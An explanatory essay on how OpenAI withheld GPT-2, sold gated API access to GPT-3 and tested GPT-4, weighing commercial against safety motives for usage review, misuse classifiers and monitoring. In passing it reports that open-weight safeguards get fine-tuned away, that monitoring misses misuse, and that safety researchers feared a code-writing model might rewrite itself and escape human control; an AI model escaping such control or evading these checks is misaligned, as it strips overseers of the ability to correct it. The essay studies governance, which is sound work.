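# OpenAI's gated release of GPT-3 and pre-launch testing of GPT-4 as forms of restraint

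## Model weights, APIs and the earlier withholding of GPT-2

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, then the largest publicly described language model. Customers whose uses OpenAI had approved sent text to the model over the internet and got text back, but they never received the model's files. In March 2023 the company launched a much stronger successor, GPT-4, after testing and adjusting it for more than half a year. Both decisions fell between keeping a model inside the laboratory and publishing it for anyone to copy.

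This middle course matters to AI governance because it may be a form of restraint, in which a developer gives up something it could have had, such as an earlier launch or wider sales, to lower a risk to others. It was also a way to make money, so any assessment of it has to distinguish the two motives.

### Language models and their weights

GPT-2, the direct ancestor of GPT-3, is a language model, a program that predicts text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how the company trained it only to guess the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. After each round of guesses, the training software compared them with the actual next words and slightly changed the strengths of the connections inside the model, a large network of simple calculating units. Those strengths are the model's weights, and the largest GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion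 of them.

GPT-2 writes by predicting a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process with the longer text. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share risky work, reproduces a sample that OpenAI showcased in 2019. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a plausible news story that included an evolutionary biologist called Dr. Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz.

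A developer can keep changing a model after this first training. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and the developer trains it to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. Developers also use red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail or cause harm, to find faults before release.

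*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the resulting weights are a file that can be copied for almost nothing. If the developer posts that file for anyone to download, the model is "open-weight", and the release cannot be reversed. Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but they cannot remove copies on private disks, whose owners can post them again elsewhere. A company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas fixes to open weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out, help only if downstream developers choose to install them.

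Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the developer's safety training. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and with enough data and effort they could do the same to any model. Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens safeguards by accident.

An application programming interface (API) lets people use a model without getting a copy of it. A customer's program sends text to the model on the developer's servers and gets a reply. Because every request goes through those servers, the developer can watch for abuse, update its filters, cut off a customer or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts these powers with what happens after a download, when people can copy and modify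 the model out of the developer's sight. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the general approach, in which people use the model at arm's length, under rules, and cannot copy or alter it.

The arrangement depends on the developer's security, because a thief who took the weights could remove the safeguards as easily as someone who downloads openly released weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

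### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model. AI researchers normally posted their trained models online with the paper, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI posted the paper, some code and a small version with 124 million weights, less than a tenth of the full size. It said it withheld the full model because people might use it maliciously to produce misleading news articles, impersonations, abusive posts and spam.

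OpenAI staff told Shevlane in interviews that they also wanted to set an example. One senior member argued that if publication habits did not start to change while the change still looked like a joke, the field would not be ready to change them five years later, when it would be very important. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

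In May 2019 OpenAI named its plan for GPT-2 "staged release". It would publish progressively larger versions and look for harm between releases. The version with 355 million parameters came out in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presented the method as a way to allow time to weigh risks and benefits.

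OpenAI used the time between releases for research, some of it by four outside institutions that had access to the full model. A Cornell team asked people to rate how credible they found the model's text. The version released in May scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase from the August version to the full model as a reason to release it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

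OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse. This is weak evidence that the full model was harmless, because only the smaller versions were available for most of the period, and OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

### How others caught up with GPT-2

Staged release could work only while nobody else published an equivalent model. OpenAI said at the outset that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many did so and to gain time for discussion. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

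Several companies went along with the delay, for different reasons. Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, felt it would be unfair to get ahead of a laboratory whose work it had borrowed from heavily. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues, although it thought the danger of fake news was overstated. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee attributed that decision to fear of bad press.

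Other researchers were less willing to withhold their models. In late May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model built specifically to write fake news. They kept the largest version off the public internet, but the lead author sent it to researchers who emailed him, after doing little more than searching for their names online. He thought the real danger was in withholding such models, because defenders could not then study them.

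In June Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and meant to publish it. He had put in around 200 hours of work and used about $43,000 worth of computing, which Google let him have for nothing. OpenAI staff spoke to him and failed to change his mind. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the safety of superintelligent AI, then argued to him that this particular model would do little harm, but that a habit of caution among AI researchers would matter a great deal later on. Leahy dropped the plan. (His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original.)

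In August, two master's students at Brown University released the first model of roughly the full GPT-2's ability that anyone could download. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 and stressed that neither student had worked on language modelling before. One of the students told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Google again supplied the computing for free, as it was competing with NVIDIA and wanted people to train such models on its own chips. In September, the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, also with its weights.

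When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November, it acknowledged that larger models were already out, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete test case. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person would have had to wait about four to seven months after the first announcement to download something comparable, and he calls the episode a partial success. The cost of training does not fully explain the delay, because students could get the computing for free. Much of the delay came from companies that chose to wait, where managers had the authority to stop a release, while nobody had such authority over students.

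GPT-2 remained the last language model whose weights OpenAI published until August 2025.

### What a developer can hold back

A developer with a finished model can withhold the weights, refuse permission to use the model in certain ways, or delay the launch. Withholding the weights prevents others from copying or altering the model, and a developer can do it indefinitely. Refusing permission means turning away particular customers or uses. A delay is temporary, and gives the developer time to test the model and other people time to prepare.

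A developer's ability to enforce limits on how a model is used depends on who holds the weights. OpenAI's licence for GPT-2 asked people to use the model "responsibly" without defining the word, and Shevlane knew of no attempt to enforce the licence. When a developer keeps the weights and provides access through an API, it can enforce a refusal by closing the user's account.

| Model | Weights | Permission to use | Date of launch |
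|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | OpenAI kept the full model's weights for nine months, then published them | A request to behave responsibly; formal agreements with a few research partners | Small version at once, full version nine months later |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI kept them | OpenAI approved customers and purposes one by one | Private beta two weeks after the paper |
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI kept them | Usage rules, and training to refuse some requests | More than half a year after the end of initial training |

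OpenAI released GPT-2 by publishing its weights, so deciding when to launch the model meant deciding when to publish them. With GPT-3, OpenAI exercised caution mostly by choosing its customers and very little by delaying the release. With GPT-4, the wait before launch became a large part of the case for calling the company restrained.

### A test for restraint

The sections that follow test for restraint by asking what the developer gave up compared with the choice that would have served its business best. Withholding something is not enough, because companies also do so for commercial reasons, as soft-drink makers do with their recipes. A decision that involved no sacrifice may still have made the world safer, but it does not count as restraint. If the developer did give something up, the remaining question is whether it acted out of concern for others or the product was simply not ready.

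By this measure, withholding GPT-2 was real restraint, though it cost OpenAI no sales because the company had no commercial product in February 2019. OpenAI did lose goodwill. Many researchers took the talk of danger for self-promotion, and even a sympathetic one, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". But the secrecy also brought OpenAI a great deal of attention, which has some value to a young company.

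The comparison changed in July 2019, when OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which also became its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft would be the preferred partner for bringing OpenAI's technology to market, according to KTVU's *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* (2019). *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasted the deal with the company's founding purpose. From then on OpenAI's weights were an asset, and any company planning to sell access to such an asset would keep it private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open publication, listing income first and control of misuse third. Withholding GPT-3's weights is therefore weak evidence of restraint under the test. Turning customers away and keeping a saleable model off the market for months are stronger evidence.

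The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the choice a company did not make, so the size of the sacrifice is always an estimate. A selfish but sensible company would also do some testing anyway, since a scandal drives away customers, and only caution beyond that amount is restraint. RLHF is particularly hard to classify, because the same training can make a model less likely to help with a crime and more pleasant to use.

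### Timeline, 2019 to 2023

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and publishes only the smallest version.
- 22 July 2019: Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI.
- 5 November 2019: OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2.
- 28 May 2020: OpenAI researchers post the paper describing GPT-3.
- 11 June 2020: OpenAI opens its API, running GPT-3 models, as a private beta.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a free chat service built on a successor to GPT-3.
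- 7 February 2023: Microsoft introduces the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot that, as the company later confirms, runs on GPT-4.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI launches GPT-4 under its own name.

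## Why OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it

GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was much larger. According to Shevlane, its largest version had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI used more than 100 times as much computation to train it, on about 50 times as much text. It could do tasks that nobody had specifically trained it for. In one example from the GPT-3 paper, the user asks for a translation from English to French, shows that "sea otter" becomes "loutre de mer" and then types "cheese", and the model should continue with "fromage". OpenAI's researchers called this few-shot learning because the model was given a few examples instead of thousands.

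GPT-3 could also write fake news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of such articles, so it had at least as much reason to withhold GPT-3's weights. But by 2020 it also had investors and plans to sell products. VentureBeat's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* remarked that the company seemed less concerned about sharing the larger model than it had been about GPT-2, and that its release dates had followed its business plan. This timing is weak evidence of motive, since most companies would publish a paper shortly before launching the product based on it.

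### The reasons OpenAI gave

When OpenAI announced the API on 11 June 2020, it gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. (It revised the post on 18 September, so some of the wording may be later than the launch.) Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were also so large and expensive to run that only bigger companies could have used them if they had been published, whereas an API would make them available to small businesses. Lastly, an API would let OpenAI respond to misuse. Since it was hard to predict how people would use the models, the company thought it "inherently safer" to offer an API and widen access over time than to publish a model and be unable to adjust access later.

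Only income and the risk of misuse are reasons to withhold the weights. GPT-3 was hard to run, which explains why small firms needed an API, but OpenAI could have offered them one and published the weights as well. That difficulty also somewhat weakens the misuse argument, because a lone spammer has little use for a model that only large companies can run. The income argument is stronger than OpenAI made it sound, because any cloud company could have sold access to GPT-3 in competition with OpenAI if the weights had been published.

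OpenAI also had to explain why it was selling access to GPT-3 after its warnings about GPT-2. It said it could prevent misuse better this time by limiting access to approved customers and purposes. It did not argue that GPT-3 was less dangerous than GPT-2.

OpenAI opened the API as a private beta, a trial for selected customers, saying it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. By 22 September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications. Keeping would-be customers waiting loses sales, so the slow opening is some evidence of restraint. But a company with a new service and limited computing power might have rationed access anyway.

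### From internal tool to product

The API began as an idea for an internal research tool, not as a safety measure. For his dissertation, Shevlane conducted 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field between 2019 and 2021, using pseudonyms for the OpenAI staff. An employee he calls Cameron dated the API to about January 2020, when some researchers proposed a proper internal service for querying the company's larger models. They had noticed that the company learned more about a model when more colleagues tried it. People soon realised that the service might be good enough to sell. Cameron mentioned the agreement with Microsoft and "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and said that making some would help the relationship with Microsoft.

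Another employee, Robin, told Shevlane that putting models behind an API followed up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2". Both accounts may be true. Researchers could have built the tool for their own convenience, and colleagues could then have seen that it gave them the control they had lacked in 2019, when students rebuilt GPT-2. Shevlane describes the API as part of a strategy against misuse, but he does not say that OpenAI's leaders planned it that way. He allows that it may have emerged mainly as a business strategy, with the protection against misuse as a bonus.

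### A quiet paper and a loud product

Cameron also described a delay that brought OpenAI no income. GPT-3 had existed "for a long time" before the paper appeared on 28 May 2020, and staff held the paper back because they were worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's. Another laboratory could have published first and taken the credit, and Cameron remembered the wait as tense. The delay was a small act of restraint, though Cameron said that it amounted to months and "doesn't really count".

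It is unclear how many months OpenAI deliberately waited. If staff were already using GPT-3 through the internal service in January, the model was more than four months old when the paper came out. But some of that time must have gone into testing the model and writing a long paper with 31 authors, and Cameron does not separate that work from the deliberate waiting.

The researchers also tried to make the paper unexciting. They filled it with graphs and interdisciplinary analysis, and Cameron called it "a really big, dull paper". They gave little prominence to samples of the model's writing, which would have been the easiest way for an outsider to see what it could do. OpenAI published no blog post, and the researchers announced the paper themselves on Twitter. They also played down expectations in a press statement for the AI conference NeurIPS, where they said that "we are probably approaching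 the limits of scaling". They may have believed this or may have been playing GPT-3 down, but it was wrong.

The GPT-3 paper drew fairly little attention for almost two months. Then, in mid-July, early users of the API began to post what they had made with it. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from 12 to 22 July and found that mentions of GPT-3 rose from close to zero to about 900 every three hours. The most popular tweets showed the model writing working software. Google searches for GPT-3 peaked in the week of 19 July. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020) described a rush of demonstrations, from story generators to search engines, and quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that "the hype is way too much".

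Shevlane points out that different parts of OpenAI ran the research project and the product. The researchers wanted little attention, but the product needed publicity to succeed. Because OpenAI launched the API so soon after the paper, its customers gave GPT-3 the publicity that the researchers had tried to avoid. The API let the company stop individual misusers, but it also showed everyone else how capable the model was.

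### The licence to Microsoft

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3. OpenAI said the deal allowed Microsoft to use the model in its own products and services, and that API customers would keep their access.

Microsoft got much more than those customers did. GeekWire reported that Microsoft alone would have GPT-3's code and the advances behind it, and Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft* added that the company could offer the model to its own customers. In a statement to The Verge, reproduced in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company hoped to build the technical advances in the code into its products. These reports mention the code but not the weights. Microsoft presumably received both, since it could hardly have run GPT-3 itself without the weights.

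Some API customers were unconcerned about Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3. Alan Walton of Latitude, an entertainment software company, called his day a "normal Tuesday", according to Tech Brew's *Microsoft will exclusively license OpenAI's GPT-3 model* (2020). Miles Feldstein, whose startup automated email, predicted that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to build a competing tool. Microsoft later began selling access to the model directly, with safeguards meant to help business customers prevent harmful uses, according to its *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models*.

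The public reaction was harsher. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, tweeted that it was "essentially captured by Microsoft", according to Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI’s GPT-3*. MIT Technology Review complained that a laboratory founded to benefit humanity was now benefiting one of the world's richest companies. Microsoft had said the licence would help democratise AI, and critics asked why OpenAI did not simply publish the code instead.

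These critics mostly objected that OpenAI had broken its promise of openness, which is a separate issue from safety. A developer worried about misuse could reasonably share a model with one large company that had good security and a reputation to lose. It is harder to find a safety reason for making the licence exclusive. Fewer copies are easier to guard, but exclusivity also has commercial value because it stops Microsoft's competitors from getting the same licence. From September 2020, the secrecy of GPT-3 was therefore part of what OpenAI had sold. Anyone at the company who later wanted to publish the weights would have had to consider its agreement with Microsoft as well as the risk of misuse.

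### The dispute inside OpenAI

The journalist Karen Hao investigated the launch for *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book that is sharply critical of OpenAI. According to a summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, OpenAI had set up a division called Applied, under Mira Murati, to build the API and find ways to make money from it. The division's leaders argued that giving outsiders controlled access to the model was the safest way to learn how it would behave and the quickest way to bring in revenue. Safety researchers close to Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, and his sister Daniela replied that exposing the public to the model before enough testing was exactly the danger.

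GPT-3's skill at programming deepened the disagreement. It thrilled the product staff, but according to SuperSummary's guide to *Empire of AI*, the safety researchers feared that a program able to write good code might one day rewrite its own code and escape human control. GPT-3 was far from able to do this, but they were thinking about its successors.

According to Hao, OpenAI went ahead with the launch after rumours spread that Google might soon release a comparable system, though neither side had won the argument. Google turned out to be more cautious with its own conversational model, LaMDA, than OpenAI was with GPT-3. If Hao is right, OpenAI timed the launch in response to a mistaken fear of a competitor.

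The safety researchers did not oppose building such models. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-3 paper and had pushed to make the model so large. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, he wanted "lead time". If AGI was coming anyway, he reasoned, OpenAI should get ahead and use the head start to work on safety. In the chapter *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes Amodei's position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. The API went against the second part of that plan because it gave customers access to the new model within weeks of the paper.

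Toward the end of 2020 the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI, and in 2021 they announced a new company, Anthropic. Many onlookers concluded that they left because OpenAI's commercial interests conflicted with safety, and pointed to the API as the prime example. Shevlane, writing in early 2022, called this an inference and noted that the researchers had not publicly criticised OpenAI.

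Later reporting partly supports the inference. Hao writes that Amodei was alarmed by Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal and by what he saw as a habit of telling people whatever would win their agreement. But she also sees the split as a power struggle, as does Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Hagey interviewed current and former employees of both companies for an article that To Vima republished in 2026. She describes quarrels over credit and promotion, and over whether Greg Brockman, a co-founder, could work on the language models. By March 2020, three months before the API launch, relations were so bad that Altman had the executives write reviews of one another. When Altman asked him to stay, Amodei demanded to report directly to the board and said that he could not work with Brockman.

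A memo Amodei wrote is the closest thing to a statement of his own view from the time. As Hagey recounts it, he contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the wider dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market, so he was not rejecting commerce as such. The departures show that senior people distrusted how OpenAI made decisions, but they are weak evidence that the API itself drove anyone out.

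### A commercial choice or a safety choice

OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3's weights private is consistent with two explanations. The company may have made an ordinary commercial decision that also gave it some control over misuse, or it may have wanted that control and sold access to pay for it.

The commercial explanation needs fewer assumptions. OpenAI had to satisfy an investor that had committed a billion dollars, staff saw early on that the internal tool might sell, and within four months of the launch the company had licensed the model exclusively to that investor. Its later conduct also supports this explanation. OpenAI had published GPT-2 once similar models were public, but it kept GPT-3's weights private long after downloadable models had outperformed it, when fear of misuse could no longer explain the secrecy.

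A purely commercial company would have had little reason to delay the paper or make it dull, and would probably have given customers access faster. Concern about risk seems to have affected how OpenAI presented GPT-3 and who could use it, but the commercial motive is enough to explain why OpenAI kept the weights private.

Better evidence would come from cases where preventing misuse and making money called for different decisions. Internal records from early 2020 could show whether executives seriously considered publishing the weights, and what objections they raised. A list of rejected customers would also help, especially if it included well-paying ones whose plans were lawful and unlikely to embarrass OpenAI. The terms of the Microsoft licence would show whether OpenAI held its largest partner to the same rules on misuse as a small startup. Looser rules for Microsoft would suggest that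 OpenAI put money ahead of those rules.

Selling access through an API was more cautious than publishing GPT-3's weights, but that comparison also overstates OpenAI's caution because it leaves out the option of waiting. OpenAI could have kept GPT-3 in the laboratory, or shown it only to outside researchers, until it had tested the model further. Its own safety staff wanted roughly that.

### The scaling results as a spur to rivals

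Connor Leahy, the student who had rebuilt GPT-2 and then decided not to publish his version, thought that OpenAI should have guarded the evidence that bigger models work better, rather than the model itself. He told Shevlane that most researchers had considered it silly to improve models simply by making them bigger, and that this prejudice had usefully slowed the field until GPT-3 ended it. Leahy called this "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". By then he favoured publishing a model like GPT-3, so that researchers without much money could study it and learn how to make its successors safe.

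His objection depends on who gains from each kind of disclosure. The weights would have been most useful to people who could not train such a model themselves, including spammers and propagandists. A rich laboratory that wanted to build something better than GPT-3 needed the weights less than it needed evidence that an already public design kept improving as it grew, and so was worth risking the money on. OpenAI published that evidence. In January 2020 its researchers described how performance rose predictably with the size of the model, the amount of text and the computation, and the GPT-3 paper then showed what a far larger model could do. Cameron's colleagues evidently saw the danger, since they tried to write a dull paper. OpenAI later used the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a release speeds up a race between developers and lowers their safety standards.

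It is uncertain how much GPT-3 sped up OpenAI's rivals. According to Hao, researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies quickly grasped its importance, but many of their executives remained hesitant until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. She links the early interest to the launch of the API, so the product may have mattered more than the paper, contrary to what Leahy supposed. Other laboratories might have made the same discovery soon afterwards, and OpenAI's staff feared that someone would publish first. Hao rejects the idea that the discovery was inevitable, arguing that few organisations had the money and conviction to try.

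The objection also doesn't support releasing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could have measured GPT-3's abilities and drawn the same conclusion about size. To slow its rivals down, OpenAI would have had to keep both the results and the product to itself. It would have lost the income and much of the credit, and had a harder time recruiting researchers, who usually want to publish. That would have been a much larger sacrifice than withholding weights it was about to sell access to. The API also showed competitors that a company could make a business of renting out a model under rules. AI21 Labs and Cohere soon adopted the same approach, with usage guidelines very similar to OpenAI's, which is an effect that cautious people could welcome.

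## How the API controlled what people did with GPT-3

OpenAI had promised to limit GPT-3 to approved customers and purposes, and it did this through a series of checks before and after a customer's product went live. According to Shevlane, OpenAI's documentation suggested that a chatbot that answered only maths questions would probably be acceptable, while the company wanted to avoid chatbots that would talk about anything.

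### From the waiting list to a live product

In 2020 the tutor's developer would first have joined a waiting list. The form had questions about applicants' backgrounds and reasons for wanting access, according to Educative's *Accessing the OpenAI API*, and OpenAI admitted people in batches. After getting access, the developer could experiment with GPT-3 on a web page called the Playground, then write a program that sent text to the model through the API.

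The developer also had to follow OpenAI's usage rules. The company treated some uses as generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and forbade others, such as spam. It judged the rest case by case, based partly on how sensitive the subject was. By early 2022, according to Shevlane, the rules excluded political applications, adult content, targeted advertising and work in high-stakes settings such as psychiatry or credit checks.

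Before the tutor could open to students, it had to pass a production review. The review covered whether OpenAI currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the developer would do about misuse. Open-endedness was a key factor because a product that let anyone produce large amounts of text on any subject would in effect have given its users full access to GPT-3 without OpenAI's checks. Developers could reduce that risk by having a person review the output, restricting who could log in, limiting the length of texts, or keeping the product to one topic.

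The wording of the requests sent to GPT-3 could keep the tutor on topic. In Shevlane's example, the tutor puts each student's question below a few sample questions and answers. Most are about maths, but one asks about an American presidential election, and the sample answer is an apology that the tutor only deals with mathematics. GPT-3 tends to continue a pattern, so it should turn away other off-topic questions in the same way. OpenAI could check automatically that every request still began with the agreed text.

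Reviewers sometimes asked for changes, such as compulsory log-ins. OpenAI also gave developers safety tools, including one that rated how toxic text was. Cameron, one of Shevlane's interviewees, pictured the typical developer as "well-intentioned but lazy", someone who would use a safety tool if it also made the work easier.

Once the tutor was live, a quota limited how much it could use the model, and the developer had to apply to raise it. OpenAI staff sometimes asked developers for test accounts and tried to make their products misbehave. OpenAI could cut off access if a product caused harm or did too little to stop its users from causing it. OpenAI also prohibited uses such as harassment, deliberate deception, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

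Few products seem to have failed the review. When OpenAI ended it in 2023, it said that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved", according to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*. The reviewers may have been lenient, or the published rules may have discouraged the worst applicants from applying. Either way, OpenAI probably gave up little income by rejecting finished products. It gave up more by ruling out whole lines of business, such as political campaigning and adult entertainment, and by making customers wait.

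### Screening 4.5 billion words a day

In March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. By then developers had built it into more than 300 applications, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so OpenAI would have needed 37,500 people to read each day's output.

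OpenAI relied on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to screen how people used GPT-3. One of them recognised political writing, so that staff could notice if somebody was using GPT-3 to produce propaganda for an American presidential election. Cameron told Shevlane that technology should eventually do 95% of the screening. OpenAI did not explain how the classifiers worked, but Shevlane thought it highly likely that they were fine-tuned GPT models, since these had become good at sorting text.

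AI Dungeon was an online adventure game in which players typed what they wanted to do and GPT-3 continued the story. In April 2021, it became public that some players were using the game to generate sexually explicit stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring had detected this, and the company asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players then complained that the filter invaded their privacy and blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

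Robin, another OpenAI employee, said the company had been well prepared for political misuse but that this case had surprised it. The monitoring therefore worked even for a problem nobody had planned for, and OpenAI could correct it without shutting down the game. But the production review was supposed to discourage very open-ended products such as this game, in which players could type anything. At least one programmer used the game to experiment on GPT-3 itself, by giving logic puzzles to a character called John.

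OpenAI's monitoring did not stop Liam Porr, an undergraduate at Berkeley, from using GPT-3 to write blog posts in the summer of 2020. He wanted to show that people would take them for human work. He had no access to the API, but a doctoral student agreed to run his requests and send back the results. Porr published about one self-help post a day for two weeks, then decided to stop. For each post, he wrote the title, a short summary and the first few sentences, chose the best of five to ten continuations and changed almost nothing. One post, which advised unproductive people to stop overthinking, reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

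A classifier could hardly have caught him, because the text was self-help advice, a permitted subject. He deceived readers by posting it on a blog without saying that a machine had written it, and OpenAI could see what GPT-3 wrote but not where it was posted. Vetting customers did not help either, since the account holder was a real researcher. Users can also bypass a model's safeguards directly, so monitoring will always miss some misuse.

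After Porr's experiment, OpenAI explained more fully to developers what was appropriate. It was happy for a researcher to show GPT-3 to friends or quote it in a paper, but did not want someone to put it on a screen at a public talk and ask it about Muhammad. Cameron found it very difficult to write a contract that allowed the first two uses but not the third.

### The theory of structured access

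Shevlane used GPT-3 as his main early example when he set out the idea of structured access. He says a developer needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, determines who may use a model and for what. A developer can build some of these into the software and apply others as procedures. For example, a company that does not want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical writing from the training data or refuse customers who want a diagnostic tool.

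Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping those limits by altering the model or making their own copy. The most important one is keeping the weights on the developer's servers. OpenAI also limited how much each customer could use GPT-3 and by default showed only the model's five most likely choices for each next word, presumably in part to hinder distillation (training a new model on another's outputs). Robin thought only OpenAI's largest customers could have collected enough text to do this.

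Shevlane's central argument is that a model is both information and a tool. It is a file that people can copy and inspect, but they can also use it to do a job without owning the file. Laboratories that print DNA to order work similarly, because they can screen each order while keeping the printing machine.

Publishing only part of a model does not give its developer the same control as an API. Microsoft released its chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. The model was useless to people who could not replace the missing code, while those who found a substitute online could make it produce any text. No partial release would have allowed polite conversation while preventing abuse.

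### Compared with the staged release of GPT-2

The API replaced almost every part of the method that OpenAI had used for GPT-2.

| | Staged release of GPT-2 | API for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI had to decide | Whether to publish a whole model | Whether to allow a particular application |
| What users received first | The weakest version | The strongest version, under restrictions |
| How OpenAI learned about misuse | By searching the internet for traces and relying on outside research | By monitoring text on its own servers and reading developers' plans |
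| How it could respond | By delaying the next version | By changing the rules, demanding a filter or closing an account |
| What remained outside its control | Everything people did with published weights | Where the text went after it left the API |

OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it was more capable than the smaller ones, which therefore gave little indication of how dangerous it would be. Once OpenAI published the largest version, it could not undo the release. With GPT-3, it could offer the strongest version immediately and tighten the conditions later.

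Releasing a smaller GPT-2 was a crude control because it was worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. The GPT-3 API let OpenAI allow a maths tutor and refuse a propaganda service that ran on the same model. Shevlane noticed that the company's account of the risks became more detailed as a result. Its discussion of GPT-2 had centred on fake text, but its rules for GPT-3 also covered medical diagnosis, extracting personal information and classifying people by protected characteristics. He suggests that developers tend to worry about the risks they can do something about, but concedes that GPT-3 was more capable than GPT-2 and that OpenAI had had longer to think about the risks.

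Banning a use that OpenAI had previously allowed would disrupt the businesses that depended on it, so the company had a reason to negotiate changes instead, as it did with AI Dungeon, and perhaps to tolerate a doubtful use for longer than it would have at the outset.

### How OpenAI loosened the controls

The waiting list lasted until 18 November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up and start using the API immediately. The company said better safeguards made this possible, including a free content filter and newer models that followed instructions more closely. Shevlane counted 152 supported countries in March 2022, which did not include China or Russia.

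When OpenAI ended the waiting list, it continued to review applications before they went live and published a longer list of banned content, which included malware, campaign material and the promotion of self-harm. It banned adult content because its system could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable material, but said it planned to allow some acceptable adult content once its filters improved.

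In December 2021 OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3 through the API. They could now change the model's behaviour more, but the altered version still ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could watch how customers used it. Shevlane had suggested that a developer could also vet each proposed change before making it.

OpenAI ended the production review in March 2023. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed the removal among several changes that customers had wanted, and explained that better automated monitoring had made it possible. Greg Brockman told TechCrunch, according to Engadget, that one of OpenAI's biggest concerns had been how to become "super friendly to developers". The March announcement also offered developers the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of OpenAI's existing GPT-3.5 models.

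Automated monitoring can reasonably replace some of what the reviewers did. It runs continuously, whereas reviewers could not know before launch how a product would behave six months later. But the reviewers had also asked who would use a product and what its developer would do about abuse. Those questions are hard to answer from text alone, and Porr had shown how much can depend on the answers.

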